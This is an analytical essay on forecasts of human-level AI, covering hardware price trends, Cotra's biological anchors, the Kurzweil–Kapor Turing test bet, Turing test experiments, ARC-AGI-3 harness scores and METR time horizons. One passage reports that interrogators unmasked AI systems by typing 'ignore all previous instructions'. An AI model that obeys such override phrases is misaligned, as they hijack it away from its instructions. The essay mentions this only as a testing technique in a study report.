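In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil described the hardware forecast as generally accepted and the software as the controversial part. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 2019. Carlsmith gives a 2020 price of about $10,000 for a V100 chip, which works out to about 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000. The forecast was 2,000 times that figure, or 11 doublings higher.

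By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. A bit-operation is a way to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths: Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each number. For 16-bit numbers, $1,000 therefore bought

1.4 × 10^12 × 1,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 9 × 10^13 operations per second

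This is still about 230 times less than Kurzweil's figure for 2019. Closing the gap would take 7.8 doublings, which at 1.7 years each gives 2039. Epoch AI's range for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, gives dates from 2037 to 2044. Extrapolating only from the slow months before mid-2024 would make the wait more than 90 years, while using only the fast months after that would make it about eight.

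The answer also depends on how we count, as the next table shows for Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16.

| What we count | Operations per second for $1,000, end of 2025 | Shortfall | Date at 1.7 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, 16-bit numbers | 9 × 10^13 | 230 times | 2039 |
| The same, 8-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^14 | 110 times | 2037 |
| The same, 32-bit numbers | at most 4 × 10^13 | at least 460 times | 2041 or later |
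| A whole computer, if the chip is half the price | 4 × 10^13 | 460 times | 2041 |
| $1,000 in 1999 dollars, about $1,950 now | 1.7 × 10^14 | 120 times | 2037 |
| The best-value chip, Google's TPU v6e | 2.3 × 10^14 | 90 times | 2037 |

Number formats matter because designers have made chips faster largely by using shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers throughout to keep old and new chips comparable, and notes that newer chips are often faster in less precise formats. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that special number formats and circuits added gains beyond the 16-bit trend. Eight bits may well be enough for the simple connection calculations Kurzweil had in mind. But each halving of the numbers' length only about doubles the speed, and designers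 can't halve it many more times.

Epoch AI's prices cover the chip and the card or module it comes on, but not the rest of the server. The speeds it uses are the makers' theoretical maximums, which real programs may not reach. For Google's chip, it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, a price no outside buyer could get. But gaming cards usually offer more operations per dollar than data-centre chips, so a home computer could exceed these averages.

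No single one of these choices makes the 1999 forecast correct, because each shifts the date by only a few years. Even making them all in Kurzweil's favour is not enough. The $4,000 device from his time line, priced in 1999 dollars, with Google's chip, 8-bit numbers and no cost for the rest of the computer, would perform about 3.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the end of 2025. That is nearly six times too slow, six years after the forecast date.

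### Changing the target

A lower brain figure changes the verdict much more. With the same prices and a doubling time of 1.7 years, the average AI chip reaches each target at a different date:

| Brain figure | $1,000 buys it in |
|---|---|
| 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's range | about 2020 |
| 10^14, Moravec | 2026 |
| 10^15, Carlsmith's best guess | about 2032 |
| 10^16, Kurzweil in 2005 | 2037 |
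| 2 × 10^16, Kurzweil in 1999 | 2039 |
| 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range | 2043 |

Someone who wants to call the milestone reached, or still far away, can therefore do so by choosing a respectable estimate of the brain.

Kurzweil himself has given several figures for the brain's computing power. His main figure fell by half between 1999 and 2005, which removed one doubling from the forecast, and his 2005 book also contains a lower figure of 10^14. Going from 2 × 10^16 to 10^14 removes 7.6 doublings, or 13 years at the recent pace, and moves a milestone due in 2039 to 2026.

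There can be good reasons to lower the figure, and Carlsmith's survey supports something below 10^16. But anyone who changes the target has to recalculate the predicted date as well as the date the chips reach it. In 1999 Kurzweil expected one doubling a year and a match by about 2020. With a target of 10^14, he would have needed 7.6 fewer doublings and predicted a match by about 2012. The chips reached that level around 2026, about 14 years late. With his original figure, the match is due in 2039, about 19 years late. The lower target removes only five years of the delay, and the rest comes from computing power growing more slowly than he expected.

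The forecast date also depends on the price assumed. Two hundred V100s would have matched Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 in 2020 for about $2 million. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. Grace found this hard to follow, since a $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour. She estimated that a machine that could replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million. Using that price instead of $1,000 brings the milestone forward by ten doublings. She also calculated that hardware matching Moravec's brain figure cost about $3 an hour at 2015 prices. If he was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started.

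### Did Moravec postpone his date?

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose over the years, while Kurzweil's fell. Moravec recounts his changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), and the table combines that account with his later articles.

| When | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | in about ten years |
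| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | the 2020s |
| *Rise of the Robots*, 1999 | 10^14 | Typical personal computer | in 30 or 40 years |
| Reprint of 2008 | 10^14 | Typical personal computer | in 20 or 30 years |

Between 1988 and 1998, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the budget tenfold. Together, these changes required a hundred times as much computing power per dollar, or 6.6 more doublings. His predicted date stayed about the same because new price data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had thought.

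Grace noticed that Moravec had "lengthened his prediction" by 2009, apparently because computing costs had fallen more slowly since 1990, but she had seen no evidence of a slowdown. She compared 2015 prices with the curve in his 1998 paper. Computing cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, while the curve implied about $1. That is a gap of 1.6 doublings, which is small for a forecast made 17 years earlier.

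Her reading of the delay needs two corrections. The text she quotes first appeared a year earlier, as Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an update of the 1999 article. The 1999 version already allowed 30 or 40 years (2029 to 2039), and the 2008 version allowed 20 or 30 (2028 to 2038). Moravec therefore postponed the date once, between the 1998 paper and the 1999 article, and then kept it. The sentence about costs is in both versions, and it concerns the computers that control robots, which after 1990 became more powerful instead of cheaper and smaller.

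The later dates are hard to reconcile with the trend he cites. Both versions report that computing power for a given price doubled every year in the 1990s. In 1999 he thought personal computers were a million times too weak. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings, which should have taken 20 years at that pace. His estimate of 30 or 40 years implies a doubling time of 18 months to two years. By 2008 he put the gap at 10,000, a hundredfold reduction in nine years, which means computing power had doubled every 16 months. At that rate, the remaining gap would have closed by 2026, when Epoch AI's trend also reaches 10^14. On hardware alone, his original forecast of the 2020s was better than his revision.

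## Forecasts from the computation needed to train an AI

Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware dates leave out the computation needed to train the program the computer would run. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when some project could afford the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI model. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, a model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could meet this definition without doing everything that people do.

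### Six guesses at the training bill

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could pay for it. Nobody had trained such a model, so she turned to the one known example of general intelligence, the human brain. But it is unclear what counts as the brain's training, which could be a single childhood or all of evolution since the first neurons. Cotra made six estimates of the computation needed, each based on a quantity from biology (a biological anchor), and gave each estimate a probability.

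| Anchor | Median training computation, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's report, but some summaries of it give different ones. Epoch AI's summary, for example, swaps her weights for short and long horizons, listing them as 15% and 20% respectively.

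The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, in line with Carlsmith's survey, and assumes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

She did not expect a machine to learn as efficiently as a child, so she raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27. She estimated that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had needed about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also inherit a head start from evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces or learn a language. Finally, she raised the median to 10^28 because some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if doing so took only a little more computation than AlphaStar, which used about 10^23 FLOP and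 cost only about $1 million.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra adds up the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time:

10^4 FLOP/s × 10^21 animals × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

At this rate, evolution performed as much computation in a hundredth of a second as AlphaStar used in all its training. AlphaStar still learned to play a complicated strategy game, and Cotra takes such results as evidence that machine learning needs far less computation than natural selection did.

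She puts most of the weight, 65%, on three estimates that extrapolate from existing neural networks. In these, the brain matters only as a guide to the size of the model. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would perform 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, because engineers usually build less efficient things than nature does. She gives the model about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Bigger networks need more training examples, and she uses past results to estimate how many. The total is

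FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets its answer immediately. A model that is learning to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra's short horizons last from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones from there to about 12 days, and her long ones from there to 32 years. The midpoint of the short range, on a logarithmic scale, is 32 seconds, so her median of 10^31 implies roughly 3 × 10^13 examples:

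10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^31 FLOP

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates of training computation for short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million, although both assume the same computing power for the brain. Most of this difference would therefore remain even if the brain's computing power were known exactly.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes instead of whole brains, and that researchers might manage something similar. Cotra was sceptical. A mouse's genome is about as long as ours, and she calculated by the same reasoning that a model that could quickly learn new video games should cost only about $2.25 million to train, but researchers had tried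 to make such models without success.

Cotra's framework also predicts that the models of 2020 would be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She didn't find this obviously inconsistent with the evidence, but the prediction is as hard to test as Kurzweil's insect and mouse labels.

### When someone could afford it

To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra forecast three trends. In Epoch AI's summary, better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. If we take 2.5 years for the algorithms, the three trends together give

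2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) = 2^1.3 ≈ 2.5 times a year

This is the growth rate of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The estimate could not exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century if no anchor was high enough.

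Strictly, these are the chances that someone can afford the training. Cotra thought they were too high as near-term forecasts of transformative AI, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay it, and too low as long-term forecasts, because researchers would probably have found another way to build it by then.

### Training runs larger than a lifetime

AI companies have since trained models with more than Cotra's basic figure of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime. Training Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, which are 20 and 500 times the lifetime figure. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 still took five times as much.

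Scott Alexander wrote in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that nobody had yet invented AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly the same as human-level AI). So a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods these companies used. This rules out the most optimistic version of the anchor, in which a machine learns as efficiently as a child.

Cotra's own version is harder to judge. Grok 4 used only half of her unadjusted median of 10^27, but her figures assume the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms have improved. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that better training techniques and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. Over five years, that is a factor of 3^5, or 243, so with 2020 algorithms Grok 4 would have needed about

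5 × 10^26 × 243 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

This is twelve times the adjusted median of 10^28. It counts against the lifetime anchor, though not decisively, because Cotra allowed for a long tail of higher requirements. She also gave the anchor only a 5% chance, so rejecting it would change her forecast very little.

Equal totals of computation can also come from very different kinds of training. GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP on what Cotra counts as 10^11 seconds of reading, or 10^12 FLOP per second. That rate is a thousandth of her figure for the brain, and the reading amounts to a hundred lifetimes. A child learns with a much larger network and much less experience, so similar totals give us no reason to expect the two to learn the same things.

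### Do brains tell us anything about dates?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought the whole approach was a mistake. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a series of invented conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec. He argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AGI requires at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but they have no good measure of researchers' knowledge and know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI requires.

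Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec, who in 1988 expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time, in about 2010. By Yudkowsky's account they did so in 2008, so the hardware forecast was almost exactly right, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

Yudkowsky also argues that brains and machines use computation too differently for one to be a guide to the other. Neurons fire so slowly that the brain has to do anything quick in around 100 successive steps, with enormous numbers of neurons working side by side. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another. One fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their work in turn, but a thousand slow processors can't generally speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. Some tasks that take the brain a huge amount of computation should therefore take a machine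 little. Precise machines can also imitate noisy ones more easily than the reverse. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of physics require. He concludes that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

The argument about successive steps is persuasive, and arithmetic is an extreme case of it, but we can't use it to estimate how much computation would be saved on the rest of what people do. The energy argument is weaker, because a brain could waste energy on every signal without sending any unnecessary signals. Both arguments also concern a designer who knows how minds work, whereas Cotra was estimating the computation needed by people who don't know this and train a very large network instead.

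Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy made a similar point in reply. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he had called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew of. He thought Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions she had not made, such as that transformative AI would come from the deep learning of 2020. As he read her, she argued that by the time someone can afford this brute-force route, someone will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky developed this reading in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he accepts most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still finds it useful.

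His reply works, but it makes the forecast much less informative. A soft upper limit of 2052 is compatible with arrival in 2027 or 2040, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Cotra also used her results somewhat differently. She saw reasons to think the probabilities were too low and others to think they were too high, and decided to treat them as a rough central estimate.

The limit also depends on whether brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to existing methods, with decades of further innovation, would probably be enough. Alexander judged in 2026 that performance had mostly kept improving with computation as expected and that no new approach had replaced deep learning, which so far favours Karnofsky. But nobody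 has trained a model with anything like 10^34 FLOP, so we don't know whether the improvement continues to the amounts of computation to which Cotra assigns most of the probability.

Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that a forecast made in 2020 had a median of 2050. A half-serious rule he credits to Charles Platt says that people always predict strong AI is thirty years away. Kurzweil's hardware date is open to the same suspicion, since it stayed about twenty years away for over a decade. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts don't fit the rule very well, and that "a few decades" may have been a sensible forecast throughout the past few decades. He considered Moravec's early forecast impressive compared with the common view that human-level AI was nowhere close. However, he was comparing Moravec's date with when he himself expected transformative AI, around 2060, not with anything that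 had happened.

### The inputs that carried the result

According to Alexander, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model, for all its detail, depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, even a simulation of all of evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model was still useful because it turned them into a date.

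Cotra's growth rates show how much the forecast depends on cheaper hardware. Suppose AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training runs of 2020. At 2.5 times a year, that takes about 31 years. If hardware prices stopped falling, growth would drop to 2^0.9, or 1.9 times a year, and it would take about 44 years. So nostalgebraist was right that this assumption matters a great deal. But progress in algorithms matters exactly as much, since both have a doubling time of 2.5 years, and Cotra admitted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Nostalgebraist also mentioned this, almost in passing.

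Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020) of programs that classify photographs. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a program from 2012, took 44 times less training computation by 2019. This means that the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score but can't measure their progress on a model that nobody has made. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* used a doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years for algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI later estimated a threefold gain per year, which means a doubling in less than eight months. Hobbhahn was right to shorten Cotra's doubling time, but his was still at least twice as long as Epoch AI's.

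Alexander thinks Cotra went wrong by relying on an easy task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and hard tasks, where many remain.

### Correcting the growth rate

According to Alexander, effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year, while Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected 3.6. They came close on spending and on the price of hardware. They left out the fact that companies would run each training job for longer, and they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year when the actual gain was 200%. For the twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander says the forecast had to cover, the two rates give

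12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 = 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 = 12 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 12 years

Counted from 2020, these waits end in 2042 and 2032. If we correct only the figure for algorithms, growth is a factor of about 8.3 a year and the wait is 13 years, so this one input accounts for nearly all of the difference.

The size of the error is uncertain because the source of these figures gives different ones. Alexander took them from *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, but the report card compares an assumed growth rate of about 2.5 times a year with a measured rate of about 12 times. At those rates, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years and 11 years, which gives dates of 2050 and 2031. The lower assumed rate also fits Cotra's forecast better, since it matches the trends she assumed after 2025 and gives a date close to her median. With either pair of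 rates, the corrected date falls in the early 2030s.

Davidson's model estimates when AI could automate the whole economy, and it allows AI systems to speed up AI research along the way. It originally gave a date of about 2040. When Crox updated the growth rates, the date moved only to late 2034. To get to 2030, he also had to estimate how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. Alexander leaves out this second step when he says that the model gave 2030 once Crox put in the new numbers.

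Crox chose a central figure of 2.5%, from a range of 1% to 10%, and acknowledged that such estimates are hard to support with evidence. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% automation to 100% takes about a million times more effective compute. Crox applied this assumption to the systems of 2024, which cut the requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. The two changes together gave a forecast of late 2028. Crox then assumed that growth would slow as training became too expensive, and his final average was 2030.

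### Does a date near 2030 confirm the anchors?

Alexander says 2030 matches current opinion, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thinks the anchors may have worked as intended, with the extreme ones cancelling out to leave a plausible middle, or Cotra may just have been lucky.

The first problem with treating this as confirmation is that Crox reached 2030 by lowering the requirement 5,000-fold, based on what AI systems could do in 2024. The new requirement doesn't come from biology. If the new requirement is right, it is evidence that Davidson's original figure, which came from Cotra's method, was too high.

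Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor much less important. The table shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians if it grew at a constant rate from 10^23 FLOP in 2020. It leaves out her limits on spending and prices.

| Anchor | At 2.5 times a year | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
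| Genome | 2046 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the fastest rate, the anchor based on all of evolution, counting every worm, gives a date only twelve years later than the anchor based on a single human childhood. If human-level AI arrived at any time between now and the late 2030s, at least one anchor's date would be within a few years of it. Matching a date of about 2030 is therefore weak evidence for any of the anchors.

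Cotra's short and long time horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which makes a difference of 18 years if growth is 2.5-fold a year, but only seven years if it is 10.7-fold. Alexander's claim that the choice between horizons hardly matters on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude is therefore too strong for the growth rates Cotra had in 2020.

He also argues that measurements by the research group METR rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which uses horizons of seconds, because they show that AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each training example, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do. Her short-horizon anchor allows that skills learned over seconds may carry over to longer tasks. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people an hour,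 that is some evidence for the anchor.

Current opinion isn't independent of the anchors either. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI, called GATE, both used Cotra's method to set the amount of training computation that AGI requires. Agreement from people whose expectations come partly from these models can't confirm the method. Opinion also changes, and Alexander reports that by 2022 Cotra herself had brought her date forward to 2040.

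These forecasts cannot yet be confirmed, because people do not agree that human-level AI has arrived. Even if they did agree, its arrival would test the anchors only roughly, because the comparison depends on how fast algorithms improved. Suppose a company trains the first human-level system in 2030 with 10^29 FLOP. To compare this with Cotra's figures, we have to estimate how much computation the training would have needed with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold every year, we multiply by 3^10, or about 59,000, and get 6 × 10^33 FLOP, which is close to the genome anchor. If they improved by only 30% a year, as Cotra and Davidson assumed, we multiply by 14 and get 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP, which is below even the short-horizon anchor.

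## Milestones defined by tests of ability

Another way to forecast human-level AI is to choose a test and predict when a machine will pass it. The forecaster doesn't need to estimate the brain's computing power or have a theory of how much training a machine needs, but does have to show that passing the test takes human-level intelligence. This has turned out to be harder than predicting when a machine will pass.

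### A chess forecast that came true

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the best human player by 2000. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

Chess suits this kind of forecast unusually well. Ratings come from the results of games between rated players, so they put people and machines on one scale. The unit means the same at every level: a player with a 200-point lead should score about 76% against the weaker player, whether they are beginners or grandmasters. Moravec's ratings for the best programs of 1956 and 1997 give an average rise of

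(2,700 − 800) ÷ 41 ≈ 46 points a year

At that pace, misjudging the champion's strength by 100 points moves the date by only about two years. The human baseline, the human score we compare with the machine's, was also clear, because it was the world champion's strength.

People could still infer little about general ability from the forecast. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single common factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. A person's test results are therefore some evidence about their untested abilities. Deep Blue could only play chess, so even a perfect forecast of its victory would not have helped anyone predict when machines would recognise faces or write letters.

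### The rules of the 2029 bet

Conversation covers much more of what people can do than chess does. Alan Turing proposed it as a test of machine intelligence in 1950, but he left open how long the conversation should last and who should judge it. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) specifies both for a bet between Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) lists the stake as $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

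Each trial has three judges, one computer and three people, called foils, who compete with it to seem human. Every judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The judges must not know the foils, and nobody may use AI to enhance their own intelligence. All the candidates may invent a life story. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

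- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking makes the test stricter than it looks, because even a perfect imitator would often fail a single trial. If the judges can only guess, the computer has about an even chance of finishing in the top half, or somewhat better because ties count in its favour. A session has at least three trials, and the general rules do not set how many the computer must pass. A committee with one member for each side and one in between writes the detailed procedures and may have to decide this. But Kurzweil can call for extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, and he needs only one pass to win.

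### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Researchers have run shorter versions of the test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human in the 1,023 games analysed. Random guessing would give 50%.

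| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored low, which shows that the interrogators were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 with a persona did significantly better than chance in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a clearly weaker result for GPT-4 in a public experiment where each interrogator talked to only one partner. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

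The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. These instructions raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen see no reason to credit the people who wrote them, since adapting easily to different roles is part of what makes these models capable. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can imitate a person. But a score that can double without any change in the model isn't a good measure of its intelligence.

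The interrogators' questions also support this view. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were also especially likely to be right when they judged someone to be human for not knowing something, so a machine could fail the test by showing too much knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test directly measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to seeming human.

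They also argue that superficial tricks can make a model fail but can't by themselves make it pass, because the model has to seem more human than a real person in each comparison. This argument is less convincing for a five-minute chat, because the median game had eight messages, which gives a person little chance to show anything a machine could not copy.

### Why the bet is still open

Under the bet's rules, a judge spends two hours with each candidate, 24 times as long as in Jones and Bergen's study. The most successful interrogators in that study made strange remarks to see how their partner reacted, or typed commands such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. A judge with two hours can try many of these methods, return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. The committee can also choose judges who know how AI systems fail. Jones and Bergen found no consistent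 link between interrogators' accuracy and their knowledge of language models, but they did not specifically recruit experts. They suggest testing experts and longer conversations.

As of October 2026, nobody has won the bet. In October 2025, forecasters answering a question about it on the website Metaculus put the chance that a computer would pass in time at 85% (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). The forecast is for passing under the bet's own rules, which a computer can do only if someone organises and pays for the trials.

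### Two scores for the same model

Most measurements of AI now come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They are easier to run than 24 hours of interviews, but they raise the problem of construct validity again. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the tasks are only weakly connected to the ability they are meant to measure.

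The human baseline needs as much care as the tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human test and the AI test.

Such differences can change a score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the controls and the goal. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

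ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. With this harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

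| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off than at the maximum reasoning setting in the standard harness. The lower scores in the standard harness therefore seem to reflect the difficulty of playing from notes more than an inability to understand the games. OpenAI had already found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it enabled preserved reasoning and condensed histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

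Either harness is defensible. The standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The other is closer to the human test in one respect, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But scores from the two harnesses are not comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's results would fulfill a forecast that some model will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 under one harness, but not yet under the other.

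For its human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. It used the median number of actions taken by the players who completed each level. With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. This result is more impressive because the baseline excludes players who did not complete the level, but it still concerns games with fixed rules and definite goals.

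### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR tries to give ability a natural unit by measuring it in hours of human work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first pay skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model can work.

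This unit makes it easy to draw a trend, but a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude.

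The human baseline also differs from ordinary work. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without an employee's background knowledge. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for someone who knows the project. The times may also be shorter than a typical professional would need, because METR usually averages only the successful attempts and the slower people may have given up.

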